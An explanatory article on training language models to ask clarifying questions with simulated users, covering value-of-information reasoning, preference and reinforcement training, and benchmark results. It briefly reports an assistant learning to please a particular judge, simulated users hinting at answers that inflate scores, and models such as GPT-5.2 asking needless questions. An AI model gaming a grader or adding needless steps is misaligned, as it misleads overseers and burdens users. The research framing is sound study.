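# Training language models to ask clarifying questions with simulated users

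## What does training a model to ask against a simulated user involve?

A language model learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, and an assistant is a language model trained further to do what people ask. People's requests seldom include all the information an assistant needs. Researchers call a request with missing information underspecified, and assistants usually respond to such requests by guessing. An assistant can instead ask a clarifying question to get the missing information before it answers or acts. Researchers teach assistants to do this by having them practise with a simulated user, which is a program (usually another language model) that plays the person's side of the conversation.

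*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "book a flight to London". The request leaves out the budget, the preferred departure time and the longest acceptable layover. The assistant can guess and book the cheapest morning flight. It can state an assumption, saying that it has found a cheap morning flight and will book it unless the user objects. Or it can ask when the user wants to leave.

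Any of these can be the wrong choice. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Stating an assumption is safer, provided the person reads it in time. Questions take time and attention to answer, and an assistant that asks about every detail is hardly worth delegating to. The Model Spec's guidelines, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions "when appropriate". According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model that works largely on its own should fill in details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. So an assistant has to learn when to ask as well as what to ask.

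### One training episode

An episode is one practice conversation with a score at the end. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026) train an assistant that writes descriptions for an image generator. One of their test cases, which they built the same way as the training cases, shows every step of an episode.

The process starts with a complete task, in this example a person's detailed description of a photograph. A language model splits the description into 22 single facts and writes a yes-or-no question to check each one. The program then picks eight facts to hide, including that the caution sign in the photograph shows a black horse and buggy, that the horse and buggy face right, that the sign is weathered and that the sky behind it is blue. A language model turns the remaining fourteen into a natural-sounding request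 for an outdoor shot looking up at a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a large dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. The assistant sees only this request, not the eight hidden facts.

The simulated user has the complete description and a short list of rules. It answers only what the assistant asks, in a sentence or two. If a question covers several things at once, it answers one of them. It replies "Ask me about one specific thing" to open-ended requests for more detail, and says it has no preference if the description doesn't cover a question. For example, asking what the sign shows reveals the horse and buggy, but asking about the season uses up a question and reveals nothing. When the assistant trains on a case like this, its question budget (the number of questions it may ask or the user will answer in one conversation) is eight, one for each hidden fact. The assistant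 does not know that number.

After using up its questions, the assistant writes a full description of the picture. Another language model, the judge, applies the eight checks to this description, such as "Does the caution sign feature a black horse and buggy?" The score is the share of checks that the description passes, so an assistant that recovered six of the eight facts would get 0.75. Some of the passes may be lucky guesses, because the assistant is told to fill any gap with the most likely choice, such as a blue sky in a daytime scene. Pranav and colleagues therefore also score the assistant when it isn't allowed to ask any questions, to measure how well it does by guessing alone.

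Other papers follow the same plan but hide different information and score the assistant differently. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) uses factual questions with several readings, such as one about "football", which means different things to different people. The simulated user has the answer that one particular person expects, and the program checks whether the assistant's final answer matches it. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary chatbot conversations for training. The hidden information is a short summary of what the person wanted, and two language models grade the whole conversation from 0 to 10. This kind of grade works for almost any task, but it can depend on the judge's taste, and an assistant can learn to please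 a particular judge. Suh and colleagues therefore use different judges for the final test.

### What a question is worth

To say what makes a question good, researchers borrow from statistical decision theory, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out in 1961 when an experiment is worth its cost. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. The value of a question is how much better the expected result is after the answer than without asking:

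V = E[best expected utility after the answer] − best expected utility now

E is the average over the answers the person might give, weighted by probability, because the assistant has to decide whether to ask before it knows what the person will say.

Suppose the traveller wants either a morning or an evening flight to London, and the assistant considers the two equally likely. The right flight has utility 1 and the wrong one 0. If the assistant books now, it has a 50% chance of being right whichever flight it picks, so its best expected utility is 0.5. If it first asks "morning or evening?", it will book the right flight after either answer, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Therefore V = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

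Answering a question also takes the traveller some effort. Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty c for each question, and their assistant asks only if V − c is above zero. If c is 0.1, the question has a net value of 0.4 and the assistant should ask, but if c is 0.6, it should guess. It should also guess if the traveller's past trips make the morning flight 95% likely, because a guess then yields 0.95 and V falls to 0.05, which is less than a penalty of even 0.1.

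The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as on how unsure the assistant is. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues give 1 point for guessing the right animal in a game and 10 for the right medical diagnosis. A question that decides between two equally likely diagnoses would be worth 5 points, compared with 0.5 for two equally likely animals. A question is worth nothing if its answer would not change what the assistant does, however much the answer reveals. For this reason, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of picking whichever question most reduces uncertainty. Before costs, V is never negative for an assistant that uses answers well, since it can always ignore the answer. People may follow a similar rule with each other. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that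 people ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information.

The calculation so far treats a guess as final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the person correct the assistant afterwards, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that correcting a wrong proposal lowers the traveller's result by 0.1, the same as answering a question. If the assistant proposes the morning flight, the traveller accepts it half the time and corrects it the other half, so the expected result is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. Asking first yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But if the assistant has already bought a non-refundable ticket, and fixing that lowers the result by 0.8, guessing yields only 0.6 and asking is clearly better. The argument for stating an assumption is that the assistant can get on with the work while a mistake is still easy to correct.

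A model can apply the formula during the conversation. Dong and colleagues prompt a language model to assign probabilities to the things the person might want, imagine the possible answers to each candidate question, and compare the results. This takes no training but adds a lot of computation to every turn. Training aims to make the model ask good questions without calculating V for each one. The assistant receives only the score at the end, and Pranav and colleagues argue that raising this score approximately raises the total value of the questions that led to it.

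### Three ways to adjust the model

Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on a fairly small set of examples of the desired behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write clarifying questions for ambiguous queries, then trained smaller models on sets of 4,000 such pairs to reproduce each question word by word from its query. This method is simple and teaches the model the general idea. But the model only learns to imitate the examples, and the procedure doesn't measure whether a question helped anyone.

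Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model so that it gives preferred replies more often. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the assistant to score well with it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removes the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the assistant does not drift too far from it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to supervised learning. With clarifying questions, the hard part is choosing the preferred reply, because a question does not itself answer the request. Zhang and colleagues have a simulated user reply to the question before they compare the replies.

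Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by trial, making behaviour that earns higher reward more frequent. It needs only a score, not example questions or preference pairs. The assistant goes through the same episode many times, and its questions vary by chance. The program compares each score with the average and makes the assistant's words in the better episodes more probable. In the caution-sign case, conversations in which the assistant asked what the sign shows would tend to score higher than those in which it asked about the season. Over many cases, the assistant would learn to ask about the main subject first. The simulated user matters most here, because every answer the assistant gets during this training comes from it.

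### Who plays the user

The simplest simulated user only answers the question it is given. *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who types "Tell me about defender" into a search system, meaning an anti-spyware program called Defender. The system asks "Are you interested in a television series?" The simulated user receives the query, the person's real intent and the question, and must give an answer that agrees with the intent. Earlier simulated users of this kind chose a reply from a set of human answers. In *Evaluating Mixed-initiative Conversational Search Systems via User Simulation*, Sekulić, Aliannejadi and Crestani (2022) trained the language model GPT-2 on crowd workers' answers to build one that writes its own.

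A simulated user can give different answers that fit the same intent, such as "No." or "No, I am looking for a software named Defender." Wang and colleagues call the longer answer cooperative. A cooperative simulated user reveals all the hidden information even when the question is poor, so the assistant gets a high score for a question that would have drawn almost nothing from a curt person. Pranav and colleagues guard against this with a rule that their simulated user must not volunteer details.

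A role-played user is a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a person. It usually has a goal, reacts to the assistant's replies and decides when to stop. Suh and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a human user and should not go into too much detail. Most researchers who train assistants on simulated conversations use this kind of user because it takes only a page of instructions and no data from real people. (The simulated user in the caution-sign case is a hybrid, a general-purpose model with role-play instructions that only answers questions.) The drawback is that the model playing the user was itself trained as an assistant, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes such simulated users as more cooperative and orderly than real ones.

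A fine-tuned user is a language model trained on messages that real people wrote. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on the user messages in WildChat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. UserLM-8b, from *Flipping the Dialogue*, is another example. Training this kind of model requires many conversations, and the model learns to imitate the habits of the people in them. The people in WildChat-1M were talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024.

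Researchers use simulated users despite their flaws mainly because people are slow and expensive. Recorded conversations are a poor substitute because, as Wang and colleagues point out, they contain no answers to questions that nobody asked at the time. Pranav and colleagues ran roughly 150,000 training episodes for two versions of their assistant. In their later study with people, the median round took 7.1 minutes, and at that pace the same training would have taken nearly 18,000 hours of volunteers' time. Suh and colleagues add that simulation spares people from dealing with a half-trained model.

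Simulation also lets the program check the result against wishes the user left out of the request, because the simulated user's wishes are recorded. A real person who wants a picture can't list everything they forgot to mention. This approach suits tasks with a fixed target better than others. Pranav and colleagues acknowledge that real people often have uncertain or changing preferences, and that they want to leave some decisions to the assistant.

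Training with a simulated user is useful only if it transfers. Transfer is how much the behaviour learned with one simulated user also helps with other simulated users or with real people. In simulator overfitting, the gains depend on the habits of the simulated user from training and disappear with other users. For instance, an assistant trained only with the cooperative Defender user could learn that almost any question will do, and then get stuck when a person just answers "No."

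## How often do language models ask when nobody tells them to?

The case for training models to ask clarifying questions rests on the claim that they seldom ask on their own. Measured rates range from under 1% of requests to 97%, and they depend heavily on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs on one set of tasks and 79% on another.

### Short questions, browsing and research

The newest models with published rates are agents, which carry out a task over many steps. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave nine of them 74 web browser tasks, such as finding information or making a booking. In four-fifths of the runs, a role-played user reworded the instruction as a particular kind of person would, such as a retiree or a student, and often left out requirements. The other runs used the complete original instruction. The agent could ask the user up to five questions.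 Across 3,330 runs, the agents asked 609 questions, or about one for every five or six runs. On information-finding tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of runs.

Models ask more when a request is obviously missing something. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing each was about. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A reply counted as asking if it requested the missing information or declined to answer, without also offering an answer. The models did this on 33.7% of the incomplete questions, with each model between 31.7% and 35.9%. Of the other replies, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the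 complete questions, and only 5.7% mentioned an assumption or a gap in the question.

That 33.7% depends on how people label the replies. The two raters first marked most requests for information as wrong answers. Sadi and colleagues later reviewed the labels with the help of an AI system and reclassified 238 replies to incomplete questions as requests for information, nearly all the requests they report. A test that only scores answers as right or wrong would have missed them. The models were also told to answer "accurately and concisely", which probably discouraged questions.

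Deep research agents search the web for many steps and then write a long report with citations, so a misread request wastes more work. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred the period or place, the technical terms, or the user's stated preferences in the questions of three existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They gave the altered questions to three agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4, without hinting that anything was missing. Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went ahead. Their reports covered less of what was needed to answer the original question, but the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader would have little reason to suspect a problem.

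Some agents do ask. In one run of *AM-Bench* (2026), GPT-Sol asked which company's transactions to pick out and where to write the output. But even when models ask, they often stop too soon. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) lists how many rounds of questions each ambiguous programming task needs, and nearly all the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked fewer. Letting a model reason at length before it replied improved its code but did not lead it to ask more. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) covers agents that turn requests into database queries. When the agents had to ask two questions before submitting a query, 64.9% of the queries were right, compared with 88.9% when they had to ask ten.

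### Long tasks with information removed

The highest rates come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 285 long tasks. *LHAW* started from tasks that models could at least partly complete with full instructions, including office jobs in a simulated company, repairs to real software, and tasks that required an agent to choose among many tools. A language model split each instruction into separate pieces of information and deleted one or two. In one payroll task, for example, it deleted the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings but kept the names of the input files and the column headings of the output.

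An agent could probably work that one out from the heading "Total Earnings". Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents on every shortened task several times to see which deletions mattered. Without the deleted information, agents always failed on 121 tasks in the final set, got mixed results on 94, and reliably succeeded on 70. The researchers then gave five models a tool for asking a simulated user, which knew the deleted information and answered only questions about it. The table shows the share of runs in which each model used the tool.

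| Model | Choosing tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

These figures are not quite rates of unprompted asking, because a tool called "ask_user" is a mild invitation to ask. The tasks also differ. Half of the tool-choice tasks were impossible without the missing information, compared with 31% of the software repairs, and an agent repairing software can often find what it needs by reading the code.

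Asking usually helped when the information was essential. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the tool-choice tasks without the simulated user and 78% with it, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. It had solved all of the original tasks. On software repair, GPT-5.2 solved 69% without the simulated user and 91% with it. Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked on those tasks and solved 79% with or without the simulated user.

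Whether a detail is vague or missing also matters. Pu and colleagues tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it. In the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 19.2% of the time with the vague versions and 29.6% with the deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase can lead the agent to make a confident wrong guess, while the agent may notice a missing detail. That fits the high rate in Sadi and colleagues' test, where a phrase like "this chief" refers to someone not named in the question.

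### Noticing ambiguity without asking about it

A model may fail to ask because it doesn't notice that anything is missing, or it may notice and answer anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) tested these two possibilities separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They drew 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions in which people had marked the ones with several valid readings. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions had different actresses.

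They first gave the questions to ten models and had another language model check whether each reply contained a clarifying question. A reply counted even if it also gave an answer. Then they showed the models the same questions with a definition of ambiguity and told them to judge whether each one was ambiguous.

GPT-4.1 recognised 75.5% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but asked about only 0.3% of them when told to answer. For GPT-4o the figures were 80.3% and 0.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 68.7% and asked about 4.9%, the highest rate of asking. The gap was smaller for GPT-4 because it recognised only 15.0%. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards replies people rate as helpful, and so seldom rewards admitting uncertainty.

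These figures overstate how well the models recognize ambiguity, however. When told to look for it, GPT-4.1 called 51.8% of clear questions ambiguous, and GPT-4o 61.9%. Part of the 75.5% therefore reflects a general tendency to call questions ambiguous when prompted to consider the possibility. Recognizing ambiguity also doesn't always lead a model to ask about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked about clear questions slightly more often (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones.

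The test would also count a reply that named the actress in each version of *Annie* as a plain answer, although that reply would serve the user well without a question. The models are also old. The newest OpenAI model is GPT-4.1, and the Claude models are listed as version 3.5 in the text, though as version 4.5 in one appendix table. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about the newest systems, although results from the agents in *PersonaCUABench* suggest that models still tend not to ask.

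Su and Cardie also repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question, as a search-based assistant would have. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku went from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2.3% to 0.3%, and none of the ten models asked more. GPT-4o recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions (62.4%, down from 80.3%), but Sonnet and three other models recognised more. Su and Cardie think that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question has an answer. For example, a passage about the 1982 film answers "Who played Annie?", so a model might not notice that the user could mean another version.

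### What a hint changes

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a request may be ambiguous. According to Su and Cardie, *CLAM*, a 2022 preprint by Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, showed that prompting can get a language model to choose between answering and asking a follow-up question. In 2023 Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT and similar models often failed to ask about ambiguous queries unless the prompt explicitly told them to.

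DiscoBench, from *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect of a hint on more recent models. It has 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points in total. Each task is a chain of look-ups in which every step depends on the one before. At an ambiguous point, the description fits several things or contains a factual mistake. For example, the researchers might replace a detail that identifies a single work with one shared by several works by the same author. The agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, which then gives a clue that settles the point.

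Tao and colleagues ran the tasks with a neutral prompt that didn't mention ambiguity, and again with one that told the agent to watch for it and ask when necessary. Ten models completed both versions. They averaged 0.55 questions per task with the neutral prompt and 1.05 with the other. The tasks average 2.2 ambiguous points each, though an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the later ones.

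| Model | Questions per task, no hint | Questions per task, hint | Correct final answers, no hint | Correct final answers, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 1.10 | 35.5% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 14.6% |

The hint made the agents much better at asking in the right places. Tao and colleagues measure this with a score that combines the share of ambiguous points an agent asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted, and the average rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. The share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%, partly because the steps form a chain and one wrong step is enough to make the final answer wrong. With the hint, Claude Opus 4.7 got through more of the steps but gave slightly fewer correct final answers.

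Asking questions also seems to be a separate skill from asking good ones. Qwen3.6-Max hardly ever asked without the hint, but 94.7% of the questions it did ask were accurate, the highest figure in the test.

The agents' behavior at the ambiguous points resembles the gap that Su and Cardie found. Agents that searched and then asked got past 93.4% of these points, compared with 56.5% for agents that guessed straight away and 51.9% for agents that kept searching and then guessed. Tao and colleagues argue that repeated searching often means the agent has already found several candidates, so it has noticed the problem and still doesn't ask. These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of asking, because the simulated user always has a clue written to settle exactly that point, while real people may not know the answer.

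A general instruction to ask can also make models ask too often. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Developers' instructions therefore affect how often users see a question. OpenAI's Model Spec leaves the decision largely to the model's judgement, but Pu and colleagues' results suggest that more specific wording can change how often a model asks. They added a one-paragraph note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions and counted its questions over 300 runs of the tool-choice tasks. The model asked 186 questions without a note, 266 when the note described a user who was waiting to answer and told it not to guess, and 124 when the note described a busy user whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.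 Compared with no note, the 80 extra questions raised the average score by only 2.3 percentage points, while asking 62 fewer lowered it by 6.6.

### When asking more doesn't help

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case of a model that asks too many questions. In the LHAW tasks, a language model judge found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On the tool-choice tasks, GPT-5.2 improved less than half as much per question as Sonnet 4.5. The extra questions may lower performance when a guess is enough. On the 20 tool-choice tasks that agents could reliably do without the missing information, GPT-5.2 solved 95% on its own and 85% with the simulated user. But that is a difference of only two tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 90% to 100% on the same tasks.

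Guessing also succeeds more often than one might expect. Agents could do 70 of the LHAW tasks anyway, a quarter of the set. DiscoBench includes only ambiguous points that have plausible alternatives, and an immediate guess was still right more than half the time.

Li and colleagues tested whether more questions would help in *PersonaCUABench* by rerunning GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and requiring it to ask at least one question before acting. On the requests from role-played users, the share of requirements it met fell from 0.434 to 0.421, so the questions did not make up for the loss caused by incomplete requests. When the agent already had the complete instruction for a task such as sending a message, the required question lowered its score from 0.583 to 0.472, because the role-played user answered with constraints that were not in the original task.

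Across the nine models, only 24% of the questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Missing requirements alone accounted for 17.1% of the cases where an agent did worse on a rewritten request than on the original. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user asked for but got it wrong, so better questions would fix a minority of these agents' failures.

Users may also be unable to answer at the start. To learn what people leave out, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and selected those in which the user rephrased the request after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version included information missing from the first, most often about the scope of the question. Because of this selection, we can't use these numbers to estimate how common incomplete requests are. Some of these users may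 only have realised what they wanted after seeing a report that didn't provide it, so a question before the search might not have drawn a useful answer.

Stating an assumption gives such users something to correct, but in Wen and colleagues' tests, agents that stated one usually lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues attribute this to agents noticing the worst gaps and missing the mild ones, which they can often fill correctly by guessing. The tests also ended with the report, so users could not correct the assumption.

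## How can the next turns of a conversation show that a question was worth asking?

A clarifying question helps only after the person has answered it and the assistant has replied again. In preference training, raters usually rank candidate replies before that happens, when they can see only the conversation so far. Zhang and colleagues, in a 2025 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, think this may be why assistants guess instead of asking. To compare a question with an answer, a rater has to imagine how the rest of the conversation would go. It's easier to prefer the reply that already looks complete, even if it assumes one reading of the request.

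The paper offers this explanation as speculation, and its experiments test a remedy more than the explanation itself. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had already made the same conjecture in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*. They add that raters don't know what the real user wanted, and that they seldom see what a question leads to, because that takes more than one turn.

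### Do raters prefer guesses?

The most relevant evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), a study of how people and language models check that they understand each other. In UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, it found that 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones, so training on these pairs pushes a model away from asking. But the count includes every kind of question, not just clarifying ones. The preferences also came from a language model, so they are weak evidence of what human raters prefer.

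The researchers then trained the open model Mistral 7B on those pairs and saved ten versions during training. Each version wrote the helper's next message in real emotional support conversations. The longer a version had been trained, the less often it asked for clarification where the human helper had (a correlation of −0.78). Llama models trained on real human ratings also agreed less with people after preference training. This is better evidence, but it mainly concerns when models ask, not how often. Mistral asked for clarification in 0.47% of messages before preference training and 0.93% after, with error margins about as large as the figures. The human helpers asked in only 3.05% of messages, so these conversations are poorly suited to studying incomplete requests.

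The habit may also start before preference training, since a model trained on few questions will write few. In UltraChat, the conversations used in Mistral's supervised training, only 11.83% of samples had an assistant reply that contained a question.

A different group, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), blame both stages in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*. They found that Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question in response to about 1.6% of requests with an unclear goal, and about 38.4% when a prompt encouraged questions. That fits the idea that training suppresses an ability the model already has, but it doesn't show which stage is responsible. A direct test of the explanation would be to have people rank the same questions and guesses twice, once immediately and once after seeing how each conversation continued. If the explanation is right, the questions should move up in the second ranking.

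### Judging the question after the next reply

Zhang and colleagues propose delaying the judgment. In a double-turn preference, the rater answers the clarifying question, reads the assistant's next reply, and only then decides which of the original replies was better. Human raters could do this, but Zhang and colleagues simulate it with existing data.

The training questions come from NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions that people typed into Google, for which up to five annotators each found an answer in Wikipedia. Annotators who disagree have often understood the question differently, so each distinct answer represents one user. The assistant writes a candidate clarifying question. For each user, a simulated user reads the question and the answer that this user expects, and writes a short reply that fits. A second model then reads the whole exchange, without the expected answer,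 and gives a final answer. The clarifying question's score is the fraction of users for whom the final answer exactly matches the expected one.

A direct answer is scored the same way, except that every user receives the same answer. The reply with the higher average score becomes the preferred one in the training pair, and if a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred.

In the "Who played Annie?" example, suppose three users mean the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. If the assistant guesses and names the 1982 actress, it satisfies one user and scores 1/3. If it asks which version the user means, each user names a year. Suppose the assistant then gets the 1982 and 2014 actresses right but misremembers the one from 1999. The question scores 2/3 and becomes the preferred reply. A rater with the 1982 version in mind who judged the two replies without seeing the later turns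 would probably have chosen the guess, because it gave the right name and the question gave none.

Now suppose the assistant asks whether the user means a screen version or the stage musical. All three users reply that they mean a screen version, and the assistant names the 1982 actress every time. The question scores 1/3, the same as the guess, but it takes an extra turn, so the guess becomes the preferred reply.

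The difference between the two scores is an estimate of the question's value. In the first case it is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, if a right answer is worth 1 and every user is equally likely. The tie rule acts as a very small penalty for asking, because a question wins if it helps even one more user than guessing does, no matter how many others had to answer it without benefit. The estimate also depends on what the assistant knows. If it had misremembered two of the three actresses, the question about the version would have tied with the guess and lost, even though it was the right question to ask.

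### What the experiment found

Zhang and colleagues tried this on three small models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Each model first learned to write clarifying questions by imitating GPT-4's, then wrote six candidate questions for each of about 64,600 training queries. The researchers ranked each set of six and trained the model on the resulting pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. The resulting model always asks a question. Its training pairs contain no direct answers, so the tie rule matters only in a second version that can either ask or answer.

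A small model played the user in training, which saved money and was meant to stop the assistant from adapting to one simulated user. GPT-4 played the user in the test. This is a weaker test of whether the assistant's behavior transfers to a different user than it seems, because both the small model and the model that gives the final answers had learned from GPT-4's replies.

The test used 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. People had marked 1,172 of them as ambiguous, with 3.7 answers each on average, and the other 788 as having a single answer. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the assistant's answers that were right with the share of the expected answers that it gave. An assistant that asks a clarifying question has to give each user the right answer in that user's own conversation.

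| Training | Llama 2, ambiguous | Llama 2, one answer | Llama 2, all | Llama 3, all | Gemma, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers only | 16.8 | 25.4 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Supervised question-asking | 21.6 | 31.0 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Questions ranked by an ordinary reward model | 25.7 | 31.0 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Questions ranked by double-turn preferences | 28.2 | 38.3 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

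Asking helped even without preference training. For Llama 2, 4.8 of the 11.7 points gained over direct answers came from the supervised stage. Preference training with Starling, the ordinary reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million judgements of single replies, improved Llama 2, made little difference to Gemma and slightly hurt Llama 3. Training on double-turn preferences did better than training with Starling by 4.4 to 5.6 points. It also beat the method from *STaR-GATE* (2024), which ranks questions by how probable they make the right answer, though only narrowly for Llama 3.

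These results are good evidence that judging single replies is a poor way to tell which of several questions is most useful. They don't show why assistants guess, because Starling never had to choose between a question and a guess here.

The scores in the table also come from pairs of models, one that asks and one that answers. When Zhang and colleagues merged each pair into a single model, like an ordinary assistant, Llama 2's score fell from 32.8 to 28.7, and Llama 3 and Gemma each lost about two points. All three still scored clearly higher than with direct answers and kept most of the gain.

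### Why scores rise on clear questions

Llama 2 improved by 12.9 points on the questions with one answer (25.4 to 38.3), slightly more than on the ambiguous ones, even though asking should help most when a question has several readings. The advantage over the ordinary reward model was even more uneven. For Llama 2, it was 7.3 points on the clear questions and 2.5 on the ambiguous ones, and the other two models also gained more on the clear questions. So the new labels taught the models something besides how to separate readings.

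Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general, including for unambiguous queries. This could happen for legitimate reasons, such as annotators missing some ambiguities. For example, one question in the dataset asks how much a 2004 Chevy Cavalier weighs. AmbigQA labels it unambiguous and gives an answer in pounds, but NQ-Open also has an answer in kilograms. An exact match requires the right unit, which a clarifying question could settle.

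The simulated user sees the correct answer, so its hints are another possible cause. In the test, GPT-4 is told not to include that answer in its reply. The program discards any reply that contains the answer word for word and counts the attempt as a failure, but it accepts replies that only hint at the answer.

The paper prints five examples in which asking rescued a clear question, and three of them look like hints:

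- Someone asks when the *Sea of Monsters* film came out. The model asks whether they mean the one released in 2013 or the one released in 2022, and the simulated user picks 2013. The model then gives the correct date, August 7, 2013. Without a question it had answered March 26, 2010. A person who wanted to know the release date could hardly have supplied the year.
- Someone asks who won the 2014 Nobel Peace Prize. The model more or less repeats the question, and the simulated user replies "The individuals who won". The plural reveals that there was more than one winner, and the model names both Kailash Satyarthi and Malala Yousafzai. Its direct answer had named only Satyarthi.
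- Someone asks how many islands the Federated States of Micronesia include. The simulated user's reply mentions "islands and islets", which is close to the wording of the expected answer, "607 islands and islet". The direct answer was 600.

In the other two, the reply contains no hint of the answer. In one, the model asked which platform the user meant for an episode of a video game. The simulated user said all platforms, and the model still gave the right date. Perhaps the answering model was better on that question. Zhang and colleagues chose these examples to show successes, so we can't infer from them how common hints are overall.

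Training may also encourage questions that invite hints. Only about 10% of the NQ-Open training questions have more than one distinct answer. The rest have just one simulated user, so training favors whichever question got that user to steer the model to the right answer, such as one that offers a choice of dates. Half of the supervised examples may have the same effect, because GPT-4 wrote them to separate different guesses that Llama 2 had made. When the guesses differ because the model doesn't know the fact, the question asks the user to choose between them. But Llama 2 scored about the same on clear questions whether its supervised examples came only from these guesses (29.9) or only from human annotators (28.8), so the examples based on guesses can't be the main cause.

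*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked how often a simulated user played by Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the answer. Its replies did so in only 0.7% of cases, and a leak accompanied 1.9% of the cases in which asking turned a wrong answer into a right one. The check looked for the answer itself, so it would have missed a hint such as "The one released in 2013".

Simulated users that don't see the answer provide a more useful comparison. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also used AmbigQA, but told the simulated user only the intended reading of the question. Making an untrained Gemma 2 9B ask before every answer raised its score on ambiguous questions from 14.33 to 16.30 and lowered its score on clear ones from 35.58 to 31.86. After training, the model scored 41.28 on clear questions and asked for clarification on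 about 26% of them. But a version trained only on good direct answers, which almost never asked, scored 39.65, so asking can explain little of that improvement. In *CLAM* (2022), making a model always ask left its accuracy on clear questions largely unchanged.

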